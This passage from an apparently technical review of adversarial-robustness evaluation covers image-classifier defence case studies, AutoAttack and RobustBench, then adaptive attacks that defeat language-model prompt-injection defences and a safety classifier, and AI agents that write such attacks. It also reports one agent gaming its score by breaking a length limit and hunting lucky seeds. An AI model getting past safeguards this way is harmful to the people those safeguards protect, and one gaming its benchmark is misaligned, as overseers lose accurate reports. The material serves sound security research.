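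These results are somewhat less impressive than they look from the drops in accuracy. Other researchers had already broken all of these defences except Deep Neural Rejection, so Pintor and colleagues knew that the original evaluations were wrong and, in most cases, how to improve them. The indicators point to the right fix, but the last two fixes in the first table still require designing a new attack.

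The unconstrained attack's results were harder to interpret on six other published defences, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. Without a perturbation budget, Auto-PGD failed on all ten images for one defence and on two to five of the ten for each of the others. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the robust accuracies of all six, between 47% and 90%, are unreliable. That conclusion may be too strong, because an unconstrained search can get stuck in a flat region far from the original image even if the attack works well within 8/255. The failures are a good reason to try another loss on these models, but they don't show that the models' robust accuracy is lower than reported.

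### Searching a few dimensions exhaustively

There are too many images within the budget to check them all, so *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) checks a small slice of them. Its subspace grid sweep picks one to six perpendicular directions, each of which may change many pixels at once, and tries an evenly spaced grid of changes that combine them. With one direction, the sweep tried 1,001 points. With six directions and nine positions along each, the grid has 9⁶ = 531,441 points, minus any outside the budget.

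They also try the same number of random points, in case adversarial examples lie between the grid points, and run PGD within the same slice. If an image has adversarial examples in the slice, PGD should find one about as reliably as the grid search does. The table gives the share of vulnerable images that each method identified at an L2 budget of 0.5. An image counts as vulnerable if any method found an adversarial example for it.

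| Model | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

Single-run PGD did worse than grid search on both models, so a small deficit doesn't indicate gradient masking. Restarts eliminated the deficit on the undefended model but not on k-Winners-Take-All. Lucas and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence hides adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken this defence with a better attack. The deficit also grew with the number of directions. In one direction, 20 runs of PGD found 96% of the vulnerable images and grid search found 97%. In six directions, PGD found 83% and grid search found all of them.

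The sweep only works on a model that always gives the same answer to the same image, so an evaluator must first fix the random choices of a randomised defence. The sweep also provides limited evidence, because PGD might work well in six dimensions and still fail in the full 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Planting an adversarial example

Another way to test an attack is to run it on a model that certainly has adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model from the defence for each test image. They keep every layer except the last, generate random images well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. The original image belongs to the first group, so every image in the second is an adversarial example for it.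 The evaluator then runs the attack used on the original defence against each altered model and counts how often it succeeds.

To pass the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, an attack had to succeed on 95% of the images. The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences fell short. One of them succeeded on only 4% against a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had yet broken. Zimmermann's group traced the low score to a bug in the evaluation code. After they fixed it and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

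The attacks on the other two defences were also flawed but passed the test. In one case, the planted examples were so common that random guessing found them for more than 75% of the images, so passing was weak evidence that the attack worked. Evaluators should therefore always compare the score with that of a random search. In the other case, the attack pushed each image away from the class the model predicted rather than from the correct class. If the model was already wrong, this sometimes corrected its mistake. The planted model always classifies the original image correctly, so the test can't reveal this flaw.

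The method has since revealed a defence whose robustness AutoAttack had overestimated. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, as the defence's developers had done. But the original evaluation found only 60% of the planted examples, and a plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes. A stronger attack reduced robust accuracy to 11%.

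The same work shows that an attack can also appear stronger than it is. In the first version, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so some changes were ten times larger than the rules allowed. The tests above would not detect this error, because they only detect attacks that are too weak. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and wrote a separate program that only compares them with the originals and runs them through the original defence.

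### Why passing is not proof

If a test shows that a weaker attack broke an image that a stronger one missed, the stronger attack has a fault. Passing every test rules out only certain faults, because all the attacks might miss the same adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and Pintor and colleagues warn that a better attack may exist even when no indicator is triggered.

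Researchers have taken the absence of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs as proof that a defence doesn't mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network, and its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic's group trained it on 100 classes of ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Under ten steps of PGD, one version of the defence had 60.60% robust accuracy, compared with 50.94% for the same network without noise. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%.

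The noise's gain of almost ten points thus became a loss of more than six, although the network kept the robustness that came from adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues relied on the developers' report and did not repeat the five tests on their own larger models, which leaves a small gap in the argument. Their result also shows the value of the checklist's seventh test, which is not among the five signs. Averaging over the noise is an adaptive attack, and it revealed the problem.

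*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree, whereas checklists mostly give a yes or no, and proposes numerical measures instead. These might help with defences that mask their gradients only partly, but there is still no general test. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with an automated testing tool, finds no single procedure that covers deterministic models, randomised models, models that handle several kinds of input, and AI agents.

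## Failed attacks traced to their causes

Diagnostic tests can show that an attack is missing adversarial examples, but the evaluator still has to find out why. In the cases below, researchers noticed something odd in a defence's published results, guessed at a cause and changed the attack to test their guess. The causes were often small, and one was a single line of code.

### Defensive distillation

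Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training two networks of the same size in sequence. The first learns from ordinary labels. The second learns from the first one's probabilities, which for a handwritten digit might be 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. During training, both networks divide their logits by a temperature T before softmax:

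p = softmax(z / T)

The finished network runs without this division. On one network, distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%.

Papernot and colleagues attributed the improvement to the gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰. But gradients also shrink when a network merely becomes overconfident. With two classes, the weight in the cross-entropy gradient falls to about 10⁻³⁰ when the logits differ by 69.

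Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, suspected that the distillation temperature had inflated the logits. Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network has to learn logits about 100 times larger to match the labels. They stay that large when the network runs at T = 1. To check this, they summed the absolute values of each image's logits. The sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary digit network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. With logits that large, the probabilities of the wrong classes usually round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so do the gradients.

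Carlini and Wagner repaired Papernot's own attack, which changes a few pixels at a time to fully black or white, mainly by dividing the logits by T again before softmax. They also simplified how the attack picks pixels. Against the distilled network, the repaired attack reached a chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, although the comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for the distilled one.

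The attack would also have worked with gradients computed in 64-bit arithmetic, which Carlini told Cognitive Revolution gives it enough signal. The smallest positive 64-bit number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a wrong class's probability stays above zero up to a logit gap of about 745. The gap between two logits can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of all the logits, which averaged 482, so the average gap was below 745.

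Running Papernot's attack on the logits directly avoids the vanishing gradient, but that would not have been enough. The attack selects pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of all the others. Carlini and Wagner point out that it rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, even if that class has no chance of being predicted. Distillation makes this worse by magnifying the logits of irrelevant classes. The same high robust accuracy could thus have come from either the vanishing gradient or the pixel selection rule, depending on which version of the attack the developers had run.

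Pintor and colleagues later made a more controlled comparison by changing only the loss. When they ran Auto-PGD against a distilled digit network, the network's accuracy was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR, which uses the logits.

Distillation did force some attacks to make larger changes to the input. With the logit margin as their objective, Carlini and Wagner still reached randomly chosen targets every time, but the average L2 change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Single-step FGSM still failed on distilled networks after they divided the logits by T, so vanishing gradients can't have been its only problem. They did not explain this failure.

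The same fault can arise without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes ordinary networks trained to tell filled ballot bubbles from empty ones. On one of them, all 1,000 bubble images tested had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step of PGD. The researchers traced the problem by hand on two similar-looking marks:

| | First mark | Second mark |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 49.2 and −48.6 | 18.5 and −18.1 |
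| Probability of the wrong class | about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, rounded to 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Gradient | zero | usable |

A 32-bit number can be as small as 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but only with reduced precision, and many systems round such numbers to zero. Random starts did not reliably fix the vanishing gradient, because it could vanish again after the first step. The researchers switched to margin loss.

### Error-correcting codes

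Verma and Swami proposed a defence that gives each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and trains a separate network to predict each digit. The defence picks the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' combined output. An attacker should have to fool several networks at once, since a single wrong digit still leaves the correct codeword closest.

Verma and Swami plotted accuracy against the attack budget and cited its rapid fall as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same plot because the curve never reached zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still nearly 40% at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, where a working attack should leave no more than about 10%.

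The attack probably failed because of how the code computed the loss. Each network ended in a sigmoid, which maps its output to between 0 and 1. The defence combined these outputs into one score per class, took the logarithm of each score and passed the results to softmax, which exponentiates them again. Computing cross-entropy then required another logarithm. Mathematically, the exponential undoes the first logarithm, but in 32-bit arithmetic a score of 10⁻⁵⁰ becomes 0, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the gradient no longer indicates how to raise the score.

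Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the extra logarithm from the attack and replaced cross-entropy with margin loss. Accuracy at a budget of about 8/255 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. They then added three refinements:

- They attacked each of the nine wrong classes separately.
- They ran each of these attacks from five random starting points.
- They counted a success at any step of a run, not only at the last one.

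This brought accuracy below 5%. The refinements multiplied the number of runs per image by 45, so they make more sense for strengthening an attack at the end than for finding the fault.

### Ensemble diversity

The loss was not at fault in the third case, which involved another defence by Pang and colleagues. This defence averages the probabilities of several networks and trains them to spread probability differently over the wrong classes, so that a change that fools one network is less likely to fool the others. Tramèr and colleagues saw no reason for this training to mask gradients, so they expected standard attacks to work.

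The published results looked odd. The ensemble never trains on adversarial examples, yet its reported accuracy at a budget of 0.02 was 30.4%, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model. The basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start, also tended to beat PGD.

Both attacks had used only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a colour value that starts at its original setting can reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go the same way. A random start may put the value on the wrong side of its original setting, up to twice the budget from the edge it needs to reach, and ten steps cannot take it that far. This probably explains why the random start made the attack weaker, though Tramèr's group did not test it separately.

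They used the developers' code and pretrained networks, and changed the attack a little at a time. All results are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
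| Several runs of the different attack | 0% |

Running more than 250 steps made no further difference, so the individual runs had converged. Unlike PGD, the attack by Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, far outside the budget, and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. Tramèr and colleagues took the starting images from a 20-step PGD attack with a budget 15 times larger.

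The developers had tested several attacks of their own, but most were close variants of PGD with the same ten steps, so they shared its weakness. Pintor and colleagues provide further evidence that the loss was sound. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically, reduced robust accuracy to 0% with both cross-entropy and DLR, although they report a larger perturbation budget of 8/255.

### k-Winners-Take-All

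Xiao and colleagues designed k-Winners-Take-All to make gradients useless. The version discussed here keeps the largest 10% of each layer's outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the final scores jump. Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues found several problems with this evaluation. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and were not repeated. Some minimised the L2 size of the change, yet did almost as well under the L-infinity budget as attacks designed for it. Besides gradient attacks, Xiao's group relied on adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network. These examples often fail to transfer even between networks of the same design, so their failure is weak evidence that the defence works.

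Running PGD for more steps did not fix the attack this time. When Tramèr's group ran it for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated without improving steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class along a random direction from an image. Within pixel changes of 0.1% of the full range, the plot showed short, nearly flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient describes the slope of the stretch the image is on, but not the jumps on either side, which affect the margin far more.

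The new attack fixed this by looking at a wider neighbourhood of the image. At each of 100 steps, it estimated the direction in which the loss rises by averaging over 20,000 random points around the current image, typically about 8/255 away in each colour value. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack needs a lot of computation, with two million evaluations per image.

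It isn't entirely clear what the attack averaged, because Tramèr and colleagues describe estimating the slope from differences in the loss between points, but their formula averages gradients. The two methods can give different results where the loss jumps. If the loss is 1 to the left of some point and 2 to the right, the average gradient is zero, but the difference in loss between the two sides shows the direction in which the loss increases. The description is therefore more plausible than the formula. Pintor and colleagues, whose attack left 9% accuracy, smoothed the loss over 2,000 points instead.

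Adversarial training alone gives a network of this design more than 40% robust accuracy, and adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all of that. Adversarial training depends on an attack that finds adversarial examples during training, and k-Winners-Take-All prevented the attack from finding them.

### A four-term loss and a missing sign

"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" is the detector by Hu and colleagues that checks an image's stability under noise and then counts the PGD steps needed to change its class. The developers tried to defeat both checks with a single loss:

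L = λ·L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

L₁ is cross-entropy, which is meant to fool the classifier. L₂ is meant to keep the prediction stable under noise. L₃ and L₄ are meant to make the prediction change after one step of an attack, so that the image passes the second check. Only L₁ has an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four terms at once, and suspected that the other three would have hardly any effect compared with cross-entropy.

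A second fault showed up as an unusually large gap between two loss functions. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with margin loss, where a gap of a few points would have been normal. Inspecting the code revealed that the developers had written their own version of PGD, which multiplied the step size by the gradient itself instead of by its sign.

Without the sign, the size of the gradient determines how far the image moves. The cross-entropy gradient can be 10⁻⁵ or smaller when the classifier is confident, and close to 1 when two classes are nearly tied. With a step size of 0.01 and a gradient that stays at 10⁻⁵, 100 steps would move the image by 10⁻⁵, or one ten-thousandth of the budget. The size of the margin gradient usually varies by at most a factor of ten, so omitting the sign weakened the margin attack less.

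The developers told Tramèr's group that they had left the sign out deliberately. It was therefore a poor choice of method rather than a coding error, but the effect on the attack was the same. The omission also affected the defence, because the second check uses the number of PGD steps to measure how far an image is from the decision boundary. Without the sign, an image close to the boundary can still take many steps if its gradient is small. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with ordinary PGD.

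Their own attack, which searched along a line between a confident adversarial image and the original, restored the sign and dropped the four-term loss. The first version tried 1,000 points on each line, took several minutes per image and sometimes found nothing. A finer search showed that the right point could lie less than one ten-thousandth of the way along the line, between the first two points tried. They switched to a binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the altered images.

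Pintor and colleagues cut robust accuracy from 77% to 1% on a version with only one of the detector's checks by normalising the gradient again and doubling the steps from 50 to 100. They made both changes together, but with a gradient of 10⁻⁵, another 50 steps alone would hardly have helped.

### Sabre

Reviewers still miss faults of this kind. The defence Sabre appeared in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a major computer security conference. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) objected that Sabre's developers had made mathematically impossible claims and ignored standard evaluation advice, and that their own figures contained enough evidence to show that something was wrong.

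The accompanying paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), traces the apparent gradient masking to the evaluation code. The code applied BPDA, an approximation for steps without a usable gradient, to a part of the defence where the attack didn't need it. Changing one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that breaking Sabre took an hour or two, because he mostly compares a new defence with the ones he has broken before.

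When Carlini reported the bug, the developers added a component that their original paper had not described. It contained a second bug, which also took a one-line change to fix, and later releases of the code failed too. Each repair produced a new defence, so the evaluation had to start again.

### Faults of loss, gradient, optimiser and code

Pintor and colleagues divide failures into those that come from the model and the loss, regardless of the attack, and those that arise during the attack itself. Dividing them into four groups is more useful for deciding what to change.

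| Fault | Cases | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss: a better value doesn't mean a stronger attack | The four-term loss | Write a simpler objective, or search without one |
| Gradient: zero or misleading, although the loss may be sound | Defensive distillation, ballot classifiers, error-correcting codes, k-Winners-Take-All | Rescale the logits, raise the precision, remove unstable steps or average over nearby points |
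| Optimiser: steps too few or badly scaled | Ensemble diversity, the missing sign | Adjust the step size, take the sign, run longer and restart |
| Code: the program doesn't compute the intended attack | Sabre | Correct the line and repeat the evaluation |

The causes of failed attacks can overlap. The unstable logarithms in the error-correcting defence were a coding decision that damaged the gradient, and changing the loss repaired the gradient in distilled networks. The diagnosis is most secure when an evaluator changes only one thing, as with Sabre, where changing one line of code made the attack succeed, and distillation, where changing the loss reduced accuracy from 99% to 0%. For the error-correcting codes, Tramèr's group removed the unstable steps and switched to margin loss at the same time, so their result shows that the original attack was inadequate but not how much each change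 contributed.

Recent work on purification, in which a generative model cleans an image over many random steps before classification, has run into gradient and coding faults. Computing the exact gradient through all those steps takes so much memory that many researchers avoid it or use an approximation. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to compute the full gradient with less memory and corrects errors in existing code. It also warns that attacks look too strong when an evaluator stops at the first random run in which an image fools the defence and counts that as a success, because the image may have fooled it by chance. It proposes saving the altered images and testing them again on fresh runs of the defence.

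## Standard attack suites and automated attack design

An expert who knows the usual faults may break a defence in an hour or two, but few people can study fifty defences that closely just to compare them. Running a fixed suite of attacks takes less work. Everyone uses the same attacks with the same settings, so developers can't make their own defence look stronger by choosing a poor loss or stopping after ten steps. However, a fixed suite contains no attacks designed for the defence under test.

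### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks. The last two columns of the table come from their tests on 49 models. The first shows the number of models on which the attack alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the models' developers had reported. The second shows the largest gap on any model between the robust accuracy under that attack and the lowest under any of the four.

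| Attack | Work per image | Beat the reported figure | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps | 21 models | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Nine runs of 100 steps | 45 models | Under 12 points |
| FAB | Nine runs of 100 steps | 39 models | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 17 models | 70 points |

The nine runs each target a different wrong class, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On datasets with more classes, the suite targets the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. FAB searches for the smallest change that reaches the target class, and at each step it treats the boundary between that class and the correct one as flat. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that improve the loss, without using gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

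Auto-PGD differs from ordinary PGD mainly in how it sets the step size. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levelled off after a few steps, whichever size they chose. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to carry a colour value from one edge of the budget to the other. In a run of 100 steps, it reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if either of these holds:

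- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss;
- the last review left the step size alone, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8/255, for example, the first steps have size 16/255. If only 15 of the first 22 raise the loss, the step size drops to 8/255. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which smooths the path. A longer run spaces the step-size checks proportionally further apart, so it explores for more steps before narrowing the search. The user only has to choose the number of steps.

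This rule beat the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were defences that masked their gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, since different attacks often succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77% under the individual attacks, but only 26.93% under all four combined.

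The attacks can run in sequence, each only on the images that no earlier attack has broken. In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, who maintain the RobustBench leaderboard, a model classified 46 of 50 images correctly before any attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of them. Auto-PGD with DLR then ran on the remaining 27 and broke one more, for a robust accuracy of 26 out of 50, or 52%. A basic PGD attack from another library had given a robust accuracy of 58%.

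### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 recent papers. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The largest drop, from 64.25% to 0%, was for a model that classifies handwritten digits.

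Accuracy fell by less than five points for more than half of the models. Some developers had used only part of the test set, which could explain some of the smaller differences. The one model that did not lose accuracy scored 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack, and its developers had restarted PGD 180 times per image.

Croce and Hein adapted the suite slightly for defences with random components, for instance by averaging 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD. Robust accuracy fell in all nine tests of such defences, by more than ten points in seven.

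These results support using AutoAttack as a minimum test, which is all that Croce and Hein proposed. The results don't show that AutoAttack's figures are close to true robust accuracy. For example, AutoAttack cut the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, but repeating two of its attacks with more restarts later lowered the same model's accuracy to 7.40%.

### RobustBench and the current records

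RobustBench accepts only models whose gradients are generally nonzero, that always give the same answer to the same image, and that don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. In late 2020, they argued on their website that these restrictions let evaluators estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks, but the site now reads "mostly without".

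The table gives the best results among RobustBench's downloadable models on 22 May 2026. The full leaderboard contains a few more.

| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | Adversarial training with images from a diffusion model |
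| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | Adversarial training with images from a diffusion model |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | MIMIR, which combines adversarial training with learning to fill in hidden parts of images |

The first CIFAR-10 record dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked that model first in June 2026. At the same budget, the best result in late 2020 was 65.87%, and Mądry and colleagues' original network scores 44.04%. The leading models still rely on adversarial training, so much of the progress since then seems to come from larger networks and more training images.

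RobustBench's table omits a higher ImageNet figure. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. The table is therefore a poor guide to what the largest training runs can achieve.

Two figures labelled "AutoAttack" may not be comparable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its accuracies were about half a point higher than RobustBench's. That difference is larger than the gap between some neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

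A model can also rank too high under AutoAttack. RobustBench therefore lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure and sorts models by the best known value. Three of the CIFAR-10 entries add a component to an existing adversarially trained model, so one can check whether the component helped.

| Component and base model | Base model | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
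|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the fourth-ranked model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on the eleventh-ranked model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse simplifies the network's internal features after training, and a neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. All three additions seemed to make the base model more robust under AutoAttack, but under stronger attacks all three models were less robust than the ones they started from. Bunzel's comparison used the AutoAttack figure of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

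Both of the stronger attacks used existing techniques. Evaluators ran Auto-PGD with BPDA against MeanSparse, and they tested the neural ODE model on adversarial examples generated on its base model. By its AutoAttack score alone, the neural ODE model would have ranked fifth instead of sixteenth.

### The dispute over automation

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Almost all of the thirteen defences they broke had already faced an adaptive attack of some kind. Developers of new defences often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without working out what their own defence required. Tramèr's group needed only known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. The hard part was deciding which technique to use and what to target.

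This is a good argument against relying on a fixed procedure alone, because someone has to read the defence's code to notice that the loss is aimed at the wrong detector. Mura and colleagues' method automates part of the work, but it selects from losses and settings that people listed in advance, and a new kind of defence may need something that isn't on the list.

An AI agent that can read code and write its own attack is a more serious challenge to Tramèr's claim. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from real research code and 24 tidy versions written as teaching exercises. The agent received the defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images within the budget. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy on the altered images fell below half of its clean accuracy.

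The best agent against the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 (21%). An agent with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

The agents worked through four stages. The Claude 3.7 agent turned 31 of the 51 real defences into functions that take an image and return class scores. It obtained usable gradients for 22 of these, made a single-step attack work on 13, and made PGD work on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a usable gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

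Other failures were closer to the problems Tramèr's group had in mind. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave no useful direction. When gradients existed but pointed the wrong way, the agents never found the right fix. Even giving them a published attack on the same defence didn't help much.

These models date from early 2025, so 21% is a poor estimate of what current agents can do. Better coding ability alone would remove many of the obstacles, but it is less clear how much it would help with misleading gradients. None of the later experiments described here repeated the test on image defences.

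### Fixed and adaptive tests of language-model defences

Language models have no attack suite that evaluators trust as much as AutoAttack. Many developers instead test their defences on a fixed set of known malicious prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 such defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

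Against two defences that rely on extra instructions in the prompt, the success rate was as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads, the rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The adaptive attack was somewhat less successful against one detector, at 71%. Against another defence, the same automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

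The success rates are not comparable between defences because Nasr and colleagues mostly used each developer's own test. But the differences within each defence are too large for the choice of test to explain.

People still did better than the automated search. On a subset of the tests, human participants found a successful attack every time, while the search did so 69% of the time. But more than 500 people took part in the competition, and a test counted as broken if any of them succeeded, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the search.

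### Agents that write attacks

In *AutoAdvExBench*, each agent had to break one particular defence. In *Claudini* (2026), agents tried to write better general attack algorithms for language models. Each agent had the code and results of 33 existing methods. It proposed a new method, ran it within a fixed computing budget, looked at the result and tried again, usually for about 100 rounds.

The first target was an OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. On 40 harmful queries that the agents hadn't seen, the best existing method succeeded 48% of the time. Two independent runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced methods that succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. The existing methods reached a lower loss on the one query used for development but a much higher loss on the new ones, so they had fitted that query too closely.

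The best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, while the best existing method reached 82% after automatic tuning. The agents had developed these methods on other models and for a different task.

*Claudini* also compared the agents with ordinary automated tuning, which adjusts a method's settings but can't rewrite the method. The tuning program tried 100 settings for each of 25 existing methods. By its sixth experiment on the same development task, the agent had reached a lower loss than the best of these 2,500 trials, and its loss was eventually about ten times lower. Being able to combine parts of different methods evidently mattered more than the number of trials.

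The agents' limits bear directly on Tramèr's argument:

- They mostly recombined known techniques and adjusted settings. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm.
- They depended on the library. Starting from a single older method, with internet access but no library, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 2.12 instead of 0.12.
- They sometimes gamed the score. One agent, having run out of real improvements, exceeded the length limit on its attack and searched for lucky random seeds. Its development score improved, but its results on new targets did not.

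*Claudini* also gave the agents a fixed objective, which was to make the model produce a given text. It therefore shows that agents can find better ways to optimise a loss somebody else has chosen. Tramèr and colleagues spent much of their effort working out which loss to use, and the experiment leaves that part of their claim largely untested.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) gives the agents more freedom and has them attack AI systems that use tools. The attacks they found succeeded 47.0% of the time on average on new test cases, compared with 32.8% for the strongest automated search. Part of this lead may come from better models, since the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 and the search methods on Qwen 3.7 Max. When all methods used Qwen against one target model, the agents led on two of three test sets and tied for first on the third. In part of one test set, attacks that people had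 already published did slightly better than the agents' attacks.

Agents have broken some defences without human help, so it is no longer strictly true that adaptive attacks can't be automated. But an agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence of robustness, because the agent may have stalled on an old software library or failed to detect that its loss was wrong. *Claudini* recommends attacks by such agents as the minimum test for any new defence. That seems reasonable, provided that a separate program checks the budget and the results on unseen inputs.

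### When a suite result is enough

AutoAttack is usually sufficient for comparing adversarially trained image classifiers that differ only in their training data, network size or training loss. Such models return the same answer each time, have usable gradients and contain no separate defence component. The evaluator should still run the full suite on the same images for every model and not read much into a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point.

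If a developer has added a component to a robust model, the evaluator should also attack the base model and test the resulting images on the modified one. This takes little extra work and would have shown that the neural ODE's gain was only apparent. If the component has a step without a useful gradient, the evaluator should add BPDA.

A defence needs an attack designed for it if it rejects inputs, makes random choices, cleans the input first or runs an optimisation loop. AutoAttack has a version for random defences, but none of its losses includes a detector's decision. Language-model defences that have been tested only on a fixed list of prompts also need their own attack. For all these defences, a low robust accuracy under a standard suite is enough to reject the developer's claim, but a high one is not enough to accept it until the evaluator has also tried an attack designed for the defence.

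## From robust accuracy to an attacker's chance of success

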